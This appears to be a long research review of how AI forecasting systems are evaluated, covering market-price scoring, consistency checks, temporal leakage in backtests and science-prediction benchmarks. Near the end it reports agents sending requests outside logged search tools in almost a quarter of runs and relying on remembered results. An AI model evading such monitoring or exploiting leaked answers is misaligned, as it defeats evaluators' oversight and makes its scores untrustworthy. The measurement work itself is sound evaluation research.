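Grading against market prices also reduces the role of luck, because prices vary less than outcomes, which must be 0 or 1. In the earlier example, it took 384 resolved questions to tell apart the forecasters who said 60% and 70%. With prices that averaged 60% and typically varied by ten points, 16 questions would be enough.

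Under interim scoring, no forecaster can score better than the market. Suppose the price is 50% when the true chance is 80%. A forecaster who says 80% gets an interim score of 0.09, while one who copies the price gets a perfect 0. Once such questions resolve, the first forecaster will average 0.16 and the second a worse 0.25. Interim scoring is therefore useful for finding systems that are clearly worse than the market, but it penalises any system that is more accurate.

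Where there is no market, a model's own later forecasts could replace it. In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun proposes this as a way to get honest long-range answers from a model that cares only about rewards it will receive soon. For a November election, the developer asks in August what the model will forecast in September about its October forecast. In September the developer asks what it will forecast in October, and in October who will win. Each answer is rewarded for how close it was to the next one, and the last is graded against the election result. Without that final check, the model could be rewarded for any series of answers that agreed with one another. Arun also warns that a consistent bias, such as optimism, can build up from step to step, although training on the mismatches should reduce it. Arun reports no experiment testing the proposal.

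### Checking forecasts against each other

The consistency checks that Fluri and colleagues proposed need no outcomes at all. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether contradictions between a system's forecasts predict its accuracy. They treat the forecaster's probabilities as prices and calculate how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. For an event with probability *p* and its opposite with probability *q*, the guaranteed profit is

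−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The measure is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.01, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057, although both sums are off by 0.1. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where an error of that size matters more.

The team applied ten kinds of consistency check to forecasters built on eight language models from 2024. They compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores on 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions generated from news articles. The table shows some of the correlations. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

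| Check | Metaculus and Manifold | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "And": P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase: the same question in other words gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did well on both sets, so its 0.92 is probably not just the luckiest of many results. One reason may be that it is harder to pass without thinking. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the paraphrase and negation checks but fails the conditional one, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. The combined figures are less impressive, because error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Much of the link may therefore be that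 better models do better at everything. A second measure of inconsistency gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

Consistency stops being a good sign of accuracy once developers optimise for it. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it had optimised for, but did not reliably improve on the others or become more accurate.

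FutureSearch reports that by 2026 the best agents rarely failed simple logical checks, so it looks for forecasts that are implausible together. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts are logically consistent, but they imply that if Russia does invade another European country, it will almost certainly be Austria. An AI reviewer finds and corrects such cases, and the agent's score is the average correction per question, in percentage points. Scores ranged from 0.96 for the most accurate of nine agents to 2.04 for the least accurate, and their rank correlation with accuracy was 0.85. The score separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, four more than the Brier score did.

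That does not make the consistency score a better measure of accuracy, because two agents can differ in consistency and still be equally accurate. The reviewer also makes its own judgments about what is plausible. Its corrections improved the average Brier score of all nine agents, four of them significantly, which suggests that the consistency score partly measures how far an agent's forecasts are from those of another competent forecaster. An agent with better information than the reviewer could therefore lose points for disagreeing with it, as could also happen when forecasts are scored against a market price.

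Consistency checks would be most valuable for long-range forecasts, where no other score is available for years. But Paleka and colleagues measured their correlations on questions that resolved between May and August 2024, and FutureSearch's questions resolved within weeks or months. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks on forecasts about events up to 2028. Researchers can score models on these checks now, but they won't know until 2028 whether the most consistent models were also the most accurate.

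## Replaying the past and the leakage of known answers

A backtest avoids the wait by asking about past events, but the answers are already in news archives, on updated web pages and perhaps in the model's training data. Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the system, and it can make the test measure memory or search instead of foresight. Xu and colleagues distinguish leakage through training data from leakage through material the model reads while answering. The choice and wording of the questions can also reveal answers.

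### A backtest step by step

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, describe FABench, a backtest with 287 questions and a forecast date of 1 July 2026. One question is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. A test with this question runs as follows:

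1. The developer picks the forecast date, here 1 July.
2. The developer collects questions that someone could have asked on that date and that have since resolved. The British statistics office published its growth estimate on 13 August.
3. The developer checks that the model's training data end before 1 July.
4. The model researches the question with a search tool that should return only what was public before 1 July.
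5. The model gives a probability, and the developer scores it immediately.

Whether a question is a fair test depends on when the information became public, not when the event happened. A question about second-quarter growth is still fair on 1 July because, although the quarter is over, nobody can look up the figure yet.

### What the model already knows

Developers publish training cutoffs to warn users that a model's knowledge goes out of date, and Paleka and colleagues caution against treating them as guarantees that the model has seen nothing later. A cutoff may apply only to the main stage of training. Developers then adjust their models using people's ratings of sample answers, and this material can contain facts from after the cutoff. As of 2025, some developers, such as Mistral, gave no explicit cutoff.

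Paleka and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has an official cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. They then told it that its cutoff was November 2023, and it gave the correct date and place, 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. The two governments had announced the meeting only on 8 November, after the official cutoff. The model may have guessed, because the press had discussed a possible visit in October. Even so, a model's denial that it knows about an event is poor evidence that it doesn't.

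A chatbot's system prompt can also contain facts from after the model's knowledge cutoff. In 2025, the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had been inaugurated on 20 January, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

The release date is a safer limit, since most developers do not change a model after releasing it. But a test that uses only questions from after the release loses much of a backtest's speed. An easier check is to ask the questions without a search tool. Most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested came out after 1 July 2026, although their stated cutoffs were earlier. Without search, the best of them scored 55.0 on the Brier Index, and always answering 50% scores 50, so none seems to have known many of the outcomes. The check can still miss a few memorised answers, because a model that knew 5% of the answers and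 said 50% to everything else would score only 51.3.

Every set of past questions also becomes less useful as newer models train on the answers. A model trained in late 2026 may have read the British growth figure, and if so, the question can't test its forecasting. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which telling models to ignore known outcomes did not reliably make them respond as if they didn't know the answers.

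Training a forecaster on past questions can also leak answers from one question to another. A model that has learned who won an election has also learned that the winner got through the primaries, so a question about the primaries later in training teaches it nothing about forecasting. Paleka and colleagues note that sorting the questions by date avoids this, but then the model trains only on short-range forecasts, because it has always been trained already on what happened just before.

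### What the search tool returns

Most search engines can restrict results by date, but a page's date is often a poor guide to its contents, because website owners edit old pages, and sidebars and comments show current news. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Yahoo Finance's page of past share prices. The page keeps the same address and an old date in the search index while its table grows every day, so a model asked to forecast a share price can read the answer there.

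Corrected statistics cause similar trouble. Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many financial databases no longer hold the original figures. A backtest that uses the restated figures gives the forecaster numbers that no investor had at the time.

Even if every page is old, a modern search engine's ranking can reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, a prominent result explained how the Electoral College works. The date had no strong link with American politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally known only during the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster in 2018 would have had no reason to single out the institute from everything else written about the city.

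In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how much later information date filters let through. In September 2026, they recorded what commercial search services returned for questions that were still open. After the questions had settled, they repeated the searches for 60 of them, using each service's own date filter. An AI judge that knew the outcomes counted how often the search results practically stated the answer, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from the search results.

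| Search results | Questions with the outcome revealed | Brier score of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded while the questions were open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, repeated later with a date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, repeated later with a date filter | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, repeated later with a date filter | 43% | 0.194 |

Most of the 10% in the first row comes from answers that were already public, such as a film whose review score had already passed the threshold, or from the judge's mistakes, rather than from leakage. The filters fail partly because many documents have no date. Only 36.8% of the documents that Tao and colleagues collected had one, and 6.7% of those dates were later than the day of collection, often because a match preview carried the date of the match. Exa's filter kept pages without dates, which explains much of its leakage.

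### Questions whose answers can be deduced

A backtest can use only questions that have resolved, and that fact alone can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A developer running a backtest in 2025 might include it, because the answer is known to be no. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out the answer without knowing anything about her health.

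Real data sets have had this fault. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues published one in 2024 with questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One question was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, which could only have resolved that early as "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way. In PROPHET, a 2025 data set of questions that resolved by August 2024, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason.

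Small percentages like these can matter. If a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.20 gets these questions perfectly right, its average improves by about 0.008 when they make up 3.8% of the set and by 0.02 when they make up 10%. A gap of 0.02 was the superforecasters' lead over the best AI model on ForecastBench in October 2025. Any system that tends to answer "yes" gains from such questions, even if it doesn't make the deduction.

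The remedy is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. The same rule removes the bias towards early "yes" answers from live scores, and in both cases it leaves fewer usable questions.

Other selection rules can make questions too easy without making the answer certain. According to Wang and colleagues, Hindcast, a 2026 benchmark built on an archive of Reddit posts, keeps a betting market only if the posts made before it closed strongly supported the side that later won. A model that follows the Reddit majority will do well on these questions but worse on live ones, where the majority is sometimes wrong.

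### Questions written from later news

Forecasting platforms have too few old questions for some purposes, so researchers also have language models write new ones from news reports, as if from an earlier date. News reports cover things that happened more than things that did not, and they often include details that nobody would have thought of beforehand. Daily Oracle, a 2025 data set, includes a question about whether a corpse would be found in a trash can on one particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimated that over 90% of the data set's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they call this judgment subjective.

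Daily Oracle tried to balance its question set by altering some questions so that the answer became "no", but weak classifiers, simple programs that pick up patterns in the questions, still got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right. Wang and colleagues report that more than 40% of the questions selected for OpenForesight, another set written from news, contained the answer before the developers edited them.

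A program that generates questions from a year's news also misses some. If a company closes in early 2025, reporters stop writing about it, so the program will not produce a question about the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2025. In 2024 that question would have been reasonable, and hard because the answer turned out to be zero. A backtest without such questions does not show how badly a forecaster handles surprises.

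Wang and colleagues reduce these problems by writing questions from calendars and news published before the forecast date. For regular statistics and company results, a fixed rule sets the threshold from earlier figures, such as the 0.6% in the British growth question. They acknowledge that some questions in the first release were still written with the outcome visible.

### Copied human forecasts

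Copying human forecasts is a bigger problem in backtests than on live questions. A live forecaster can copy only the current market price, but a backtest may leak a price from after the forecast date, and a price from the last day before resolution is often close to the answer.

FABench and ForecastGym therefore block models from seeing pages that show market prices. Paleka and colleagues suggest instead giving the model the market price from the forecast date and scoring only its improvement on that price. People on these websites also see the crowd's forecast, but they have an incentive to beat it rather than match it.

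### Tracing leakage claim by claim

Knowing that later information reached a model does not show how much that information affected the forecast. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measure this from the explanation the model gives with its forecast. They split the explanation into single claims and find the earliest date each could have been public. A claim counts as leaked if that date is after the forecast date.

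They then estimate the influence of each claim by showing the model different subsets of the claims and recording how its forecast changes. A claim's influence is its Shapley value, the average change in the forecast when that claim is added, taken over every order in which the claims could be added. The leakage rate is the total influence of the leaked claims divided by the total influence of all claims. If an explanation has three claims with influences of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first is leaked, the leakage rate is 60%.

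Zhang and colleagues applied this to three models and 2,769 yes-or-no questions, of which 1,942 had resolved before every model's training cutoff and 827 after it. The table gives the range of leakage rates across the three models.

| Method | Resolved before the cutoffs | Resolved after the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only earlier information | 1.0–5.2% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Date-filtered search | 4.7–13.1% | 16.7–18.5% |
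| Date-filtered search, with leaked claims removed | 0.8–1.8% | 2.7–4.2% |

No model could remember the outcomes in the right-hand column, so the rates of 17 to 19% in the second row came from search, despite the date filter. The near-zero rates in the first row show that the method rarely reports leakage where there is none. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B, which had the most leakage on the older questions, search improved the Brier score from 0.195 to 0.146, and removing the leaked claims raised it to 0.161. About a third of search's apparent benefit on those questions therefore depended on leaked claims.

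The effect varies with the subject. In one test, Qwen had to rank five companies by their share returns from December 2019 to June 2020, using only what people knew before the Covid-19 pandemic. It scored 0.704 on a scale where random ranking averages 0.5. Once the system removed leaked claims, the score fell to 0.613, which erased almost half of its apparent advantage over random ranking. Even the lower score may be too high, because 12.2% of the remaining influence came from leaked claims. On US Supreme Court cases, where precedent is a good guide, removing leaked claims made almost no difference (0.818 against 0.815).

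The method depends on what the model writes down, so a model that remembers the outcome could justify its forecast entirely with facts known earlier, and its measured leakage would be close to zero.

### Adjusting the score

The usual check for memorised answers is to compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can indicate leakage where there is none. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions, with differences in Brier score of up to 0.061. A model's background knowledge becomes increasingly outdated after its cutoff, which produces the same pattern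 as leakage.

Zhang and Stadie also prove that backtest scores alone cannot separate leakage from this legitimate advantage, however many questions there are. An evaluator needs some outside reference. One option is a second model that cannot know any of the outcomes but whose knowledge ages in the same way, as in this invented example with Brier scores (lower is better):

| | Resolved before the tested model's cutoff | Resolved after it | Difference |
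|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Clean model | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The clean model's difference of 0.02 is due to ageing knowledge alone. The remaining 0.03 is the estimated leakage, and adding it to the tested model's 0.15 gives a leakage-adjusted score of 0.18. The result depends heavily on the choice of clean model. In one comparison, Zhang and Stadie's estimate of the leakage rose to 0.055 when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they found no significant leakage with a better-matched model.

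The other option is to check whether the model's error jumps at the cutoff. Knowledge should go out of date gradually, while memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a jump there points to leakage.

Even a vague memory can distort a score badly. Suppose a model moves its forecast a fraction *w* of the way from its honest value towards the remembered outcome. If the honest forecast would have had a Brier score of *b*, the memory reduces the score by

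*b* × *w*(2 − *w*)

For example, an honest forecast of 0.3 for an event that happened scores 0.49. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to 1 makes it 0.65, which scores about 0.12 and removes three quarters of the error. Under the same formula, leakage helps most on surprising outcomes, where *b* is large and a forecaster would otherwise score worst.

Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by planting leakage. They trained two copies of an open model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score on its question by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The leakage showed up as a jump at the cutoff, but the jump was 0.052, while the true average gain was 0.024. Most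 of the planted outcomes were "no", so the copy trained on them also learned to favour "no", which worsened its scores on later questions and made the jump larger.

They then looked for leakage in commercial models and found one clear sign of it. They compared a backtest of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with forecasts that two older OpenAI models had made live for ForecastBench. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after it (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). However, only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller difference of 0.034, which could have been due to chance. The experiment with planted leakage is another reason to doubt that 0.078 is the true size of the effect.

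Other models showed no significant leakage, but they may still have had some, because the comparisons could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more, and in some cases only 0.1 or more.

### Systems that replay the past

Developers have also tried to keep leaked answers from reaching the model. They can store old web pages and let the model search only those, which excludes later news but also anything they failed to collect. Or they can let the model search the live web and screen the results, which gives it more to read but depends on the screening to catch later information. The table shows how four systems combine these approaches.

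| System | What it stores | What the model can search |
|---|---|---|
| Bench to the Future | Web pages collected for each question | Only the stored pages, but Google ranks them |
| OracleProto | 300 questions with answers and dates, and a log of all searches | The live web, with a date limit and an AI filter |
| FABench | 287 questions, 20.1 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood before the forecast date | The stored pages and the live web, with an AI reviewer |
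| ForecastGym | The results that four search services returned every two days for 150 open questions | Nothing new; it reads the stored results |

Bench to the Future appeared in 2025. For its second version, the developers collected pages while each question was still open, so the pages themselves cannot contain the outcome. But the system runs each search through today's Google and then drops any page outside its collection, so later events can still move a page to the top of the results, as in the "jan 6" example. Wang and colleagues report that the developers acknowledge this. FABench avoids the problem for its stored pages by ranking them with word statistics from before the forecast date.

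OracleProto gives the best measurement of how much a content filter adds to a date limit. Ma and colleagues had four models answer the same 300 questions under three conditions. Whenever search was allowed, the models used the same saved search results. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Model | No search | Date limit and content filter | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
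| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Removing the content filter raised scores by 13 to 16 points. The main test used the filter, and all 27 model configurations scored within 11 points of one another, so a backtest with only a date limit could make a weak model look better than the strongest one. Leakage does not account for the whole increase, because a model with more to read should do better anyway. The filter discarded almost 60% of the results, including some harmless ones such as schedules of future events.

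Ma and colleagues also checked 10,000 search results that had passed the filter and found that 137 (1.37%) contained facts from after the forecast date. A model makes up to four searches of five results each, and about eight of those 20 results pass the filter. If the leaks were spread evenly, about one forecast in ten would have at least one leaked result. The true share is probably lower, because leaks are likely to cluster on the same questions.

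OracleProto sets the forecast date only one day before the recorded resolution date, which leaves little margin for error. For one question, about a race in Monaco, a report of the result was dated the last permitted day. Ma and colleagues kept the question because removing questions after seeing the models' answers would have introduced another bias.

Chai and colleagues built a similar filter for the live web, but gave it the correct answer as well as the question, which makes it easier to catch pages that reveal the outcome. The filter can also remove a genuine forecast because it turned out to be correct, as happened with an article that predicted award nominations two days before the announcement. A model left with only the wrong predictions is at an unfair disadvantage. With the filter on, the scores of five models on 61 past questions fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100.

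The reviewer in FABench sees neither the question nor the answer and judges only whether a page was public in time. It withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. When Wang and colleagues had it review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning, it reached the same decision on 95.7% of them, and 14 pages it had first passed now appeared to contain later information. The stored pages cannot leak, so they provide a further check. Searching them alone improved the eight models' Brier Index by 2.7 points on average, while searching the screened web alone improved it by 3.5. The extra 0.8 points could come partly from leakage, but also from useful pages the archive lacks.

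ForecastGym has the strongest protection against leakage through search, since it stores what each service returned, in its original order, before the outcome existed. But the model can't run its own searches to follow up a lead, and stored results don't stop it from remembering the answer from its training. Tao and colleagues rank a model only on questions that opened after its release, so each new model needs a new round of live collection.

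### The early claims of superhuman forecasting

In 2024 Halawi and colleagues reported that their system came close to the combined forecast of a crowd of competitive forecasters. Phan, Khoja and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety went further in *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. Both groups tested their systems on past questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues disputed such claims the same year in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*.

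Both tests were open to leakage. The test by Halawi and colleagues used the data set in which at least 3.8% of the questions revealed their answers. Phan and colleagues discarded articles that obviously contained later information, but Paleka and colleagues point out that such a filter misses some of these articles. Halawi publicly questioned whether GPT-4o's stated cutoff was reliable enough for the test by Phan and colleagues. None of this proves that leakage produced the results, and Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that it did.

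Live contests in 2024 are better evidence. Superforecasters clearly beat the best AI model on ForecastBench's questions from July, and Metaculus's professionals beat the best bots in the third quarter. These results contradict the claim that AI forecasters were superhuman that year. They are weaker evidence against the claim by Halawi and colleagues, because superforecasters and hand-picked professionals set a higher standard than an ordinary crowd. The stronger case for rough parity in 2026 comes from live forecasts, which are made before the answers are known.

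### Do replay scores predict live scores?

Developers want a backtest to show which system will do best on questions that are still open. Chai and colleagues ran five forecasting methods on their 61 past questions and on one week of live questions from FutureX in May 2026. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.92.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The correlation covers 11 points, but nine of them are repeated runs of three methods, with all runs of a method plotted against the same live score. Four of the five methods also used the same model, GPT-5.4. With only five independent points, a correlation of 0.92 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.99. A single week is also a short test, since the team's own system finished fourth, second, first and sixth in four consecutive weeks on FutureX.

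A high correlation would not show that the filter works, either. Chai and colleagues tested five models both with and without the filter, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.93. Better models tend to be better at both forecasting and finding leaked answers, so even a badly leaking backtest can rank models roughly correctly.

The order is less reliable among models of similar strength. In OracleProto's comparison, Qwen 3.5 Flash came second of four with the content filter and last without it, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 4.7 points to 1.4. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but developers often need a backtest to choose between similar models.

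Leakage changes the scores much more than it changes their ranking. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 with Exa's date-filtered search results, far better than its 0.224 with results Tavily had returned while the questions were open. A score like 0.080 is unlikely to be repeated on live questions.

Replays that are well protected against leakage can still produce different results. In ForecastGym, every model did significantly worse than the betting market on the 144 questions that had settled. In FABench, the best models matched or slightly beat the market, but the comparison covers only 54 questions, so luck could explain much of the difference. The search tool may also matter, because it determines what the models read. In ForecastGym, changing the search service moved Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four ranked models differed by only 0.027 when they all used the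 same service. A replay score is therefore a guide to live performance only if the live system uses a similar search tool.

ForecastGym's method would allow a better test. A developer could enter a system in a live contest and record its search results, rerun it on those results after the questions settled, and compare the two forecasts for each question. Because the questions and evidence would be the same, a consistent difference would have to come from the replay itself.

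## Predicting experimental results before they are known

Everyone learns the result of an election at about the same time, but an experimental result spreads slowly. The laboratory knows it first, then colleagues who hear a talk or read a preprint, and finally the AI models that train on the published paper. How much a correct prediction proves depends on how far the result had spread when the model made it. Researchers use three designs, listed here from weakest to strongest:

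- They take published results and hide them from the model. The model may still have read the paper in training or may find it online. BrainBench, a neuroscience test from 2024, works this way, and so do the 100 public tasks of the Science Prediction Universe, a benchmark of laboratory experiments from November 2026.
- They use results published after the model's training cutoff and turn off web search. A study of economic trials by the economist Eva Vivalt does this, and SciPredict, a set of questions about natural science, was meant to. The protection fails if the stated cutoff is wrong or if someone released the results early.
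- They use results that no outsider has seen. The Science Prediction Universe has 16 such tasks, and the Predicting Replicability Challenge, a contest about repeated studies, also kept its outcomes private until the teams had answered. These are prospective predictions even if the laboratory has already finished the experiment.

A test that relies on results published after models' training cutoffs can become weaker as newer models with later cutoffs are tested. SciPredict uses papers published after 31 March 2025, a date its developers chose to fall after the models' cutoffs. But OpenAI lists a cutoff of 31 August 2025 for GPT-5.2, and Anthropic lists May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, so the training data for at least two of the fifteen models tested could have included some of the papers. The training data for GPT-6 Astra, which has a stated cutoff of 30 April 2026, could have included all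 of them.

Machine learning has a large supply of published results because public leaderboards record how well each method did. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave models descriptions of two published ideas and asked which had scored better on a particular benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 61.1% of the time, and a small model they trained on about 10,600 such pairs was right 77.1%. They removed names and results from the descriptions and never used the same idea for both training and testing. But they drew the training and test ideas from the same years, so the small model learned from results that a real forecaster would not yet have had.

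### From BrainBench to SciPredict

In BrainBench, developed by Luo and colleagues, models had to tell a real neuroscience abstract from a copy with an altered result. Luo and colleagues reported that language models surpassed human experts. The format is easy to grade, but guessing gets half the answers right, and clumsy wording can reveal which abstract was altered.

For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), specialists read recent papers in physics, biology and chemistry and turned them into 405 questions, each with a description of the experiment and its measurements. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, 32% ask for an answer in words, and 28% ask for a number, which is correct if it falls within a range the specialists set. Fifteen models answered the questions without web search.

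The models answered 14 to 26% of the questions correctly, and human specialists working in their own subfields about 20%. The multiple-choice questions had three or four options, so guessing on those alone would give 10 to 13% overall, only slightly below the weakest models' scores. Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged whether the written answers met the specialists' criteria, so those grades depended on a model's judgment as well as on experimental results. Sehwag and colleagues repeated the grading with GPT-5.2 and found no significant difference.

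They also asked each forecaster to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the outcome could be predicted without running the experiment. The human specialists were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time when they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their rating. A laboratory that wants to skip some experiments could therefore rely on a specialist's most confident predictions, but not on a model's.

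The models did better on the questions that people had rated as predictable, but their own ratings failed to identify these easier questions. They also had trouble working out which facts were relevant. Background facts chosen by specialists raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average, while facts the models wrote themselves usually lowered it. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

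### The Science Prediction Universe

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets AI agents do research before answering. An agent has up to eight hours, a graphics processor and web access, and it can install scientific software. In one task, it must rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction that differ only in one additive by how much product each yields. The other tasks cover chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and the things to rank range from battery electrolytes to tomato plants.

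The agent has to predict only the order, not the values. The score is the Spearman correlation between its order and the measured one. With *n* candidates and no ties, this is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a candidate's predicted and measured rank. A reversed order scores −1. With five candidates, swapping two neighbours lowers the score to 0.9, while swapping the best and the worst lowers it to −0.6. If a task has several groups to rank, the task score is a weighted average of the groups' scores.

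Tasks with few candidates are easy to get right by luck, so Tu and colleagues also generated 4,000 random answers to each task and used the score that only 5% of them exceeded as a threshold. This threshold has a median of 0.44 on the public tasks but is above 0.7 for those with fewer than seven candidates.

The public tasks come from 85 papers that appeared in Nature Portfolio journals between January 2025 and August 2026. Since the agents can search the web, they could in principle look up the answers. Tu and colleagues took several precautions:

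- The measurements and the grading program are in a separate container that the agent cannot reach.
- The candidates have anonymous labels and appear in random order, and the agent does not learn which study they come from. Submitting them in the order given scores only 0.03 on average.
- The instructions forbid the agent to look up the study or similar results, or to reconstruct them from memory. An agent that comes across such results must stop and record where it found them.
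- The agent must use search tools that log every request, and a program scans what they return for the title or identifiers of the source paper.

These precautions depend heavily on the agent following the rules, because the search tools record forbidden requests but do not block them. In almost a quarter of the runs, the agent sent at least one request outside the logged tools, mostly to download software. In 42% of the scored runs, the agent disclosed in its report that it remembered some relevant results. The scan flagged 110 of 1,300 runs, and these scored 0.053 higher than unflagged runs by the same systems, after adjusting for the task. That difference is borderline significant and much smaller than the gaps between strong and weak systems. But a scan of search results can't detect what an agent remembers, so the unpublished tasks are the better protection.

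### What the agents got right and wrong

Tu and colleagues tested thirteen configurations, each a model with particular software and a setting for how much it reasons. The table gives their mean scores. The first score column counts every refusal, missing answer and wrongly formatted file as −1. The next excludes refusals and missing answers, restores the wrongly formatted files, and adjusts for which tasks each configuration completed.

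| Configuration | Public tasks scored | Public mean, failures as −1 | Public mean, adjusted | Unpublished mean (tasks scored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 | −0.329 | 0.478 | 0.420 (3) |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 100 | 0.431 | 0.431 | 0.297 (12) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 0.168 | 0.424 | 0.405 (14) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | −0.537 | 0.421 | 0.214 (2) |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 100 | 0.409 | 0.409 | 0.322 (12) |
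| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 0.347 | 0.393 | 0.391 (11) |
| Doubao Seed Evolving | 100 | −0.126 | 0.315 | 0.320 (16) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 0.259 | 0.308 | 0.346 (11) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 95 | 0.174 | 0.296 | 0.264 (15) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 | 0.221 | 0.254 | 0.324 (16) |
| HY4 Preview | 100 | 0.079 | 0.245 | 0.360 (16) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 98 | 0.025 | 0.239 | 0.206 (16) |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 98 | 0.110 | 0.227 | 0.392 (15) |

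The best adjusted mean, 0.478, is well above chance but far from a perfect ranking. Opus 5.5 correctly orders a pair of candidates from the same task about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each configuration beat the threshold for luck on only 34 to 52% of its public tasks.

The configurations fall into a leading group of six and a trailing group of seven, and all 17 significant pairwise differences are between the two groups. Tu and colleagues simulated how the ranking would change if they ran the test again. With the same tasks, the leading six stayed ahead of the rest 98.6% of the time. When the simulation also drew a new sample of tasks, this fell to 69.2%, so the division depends partly on which experiments the benchmark includes.

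More computation made no detectable difference to scores. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra took almost five times as long as at medium effort and cost about five times as much on the same task. It scored 0.022 lower, a difference that chance could explain. It spent much of the extra time revising a first draft that was already as good as its final answer. In 317 runs across all configurations, the model changed a complete ranking before submitting it, and the average gain was 0.001.

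Long calculations often fail to help because an agent can accurately calculate the wrong quantity and has no measurement that would reveal the mistake. In one task, agents had to rank eight light-emitting molecules by the share of absorbed light that they give back. All thirteen agent configurations ran hours of quantum chemistry calculations. Five ranked the molecules by the processes that drain energy before it can leave as light, and they scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Four ranked them mainly by how strongly the molecules emit, and scored between −0.50 and 0.17.

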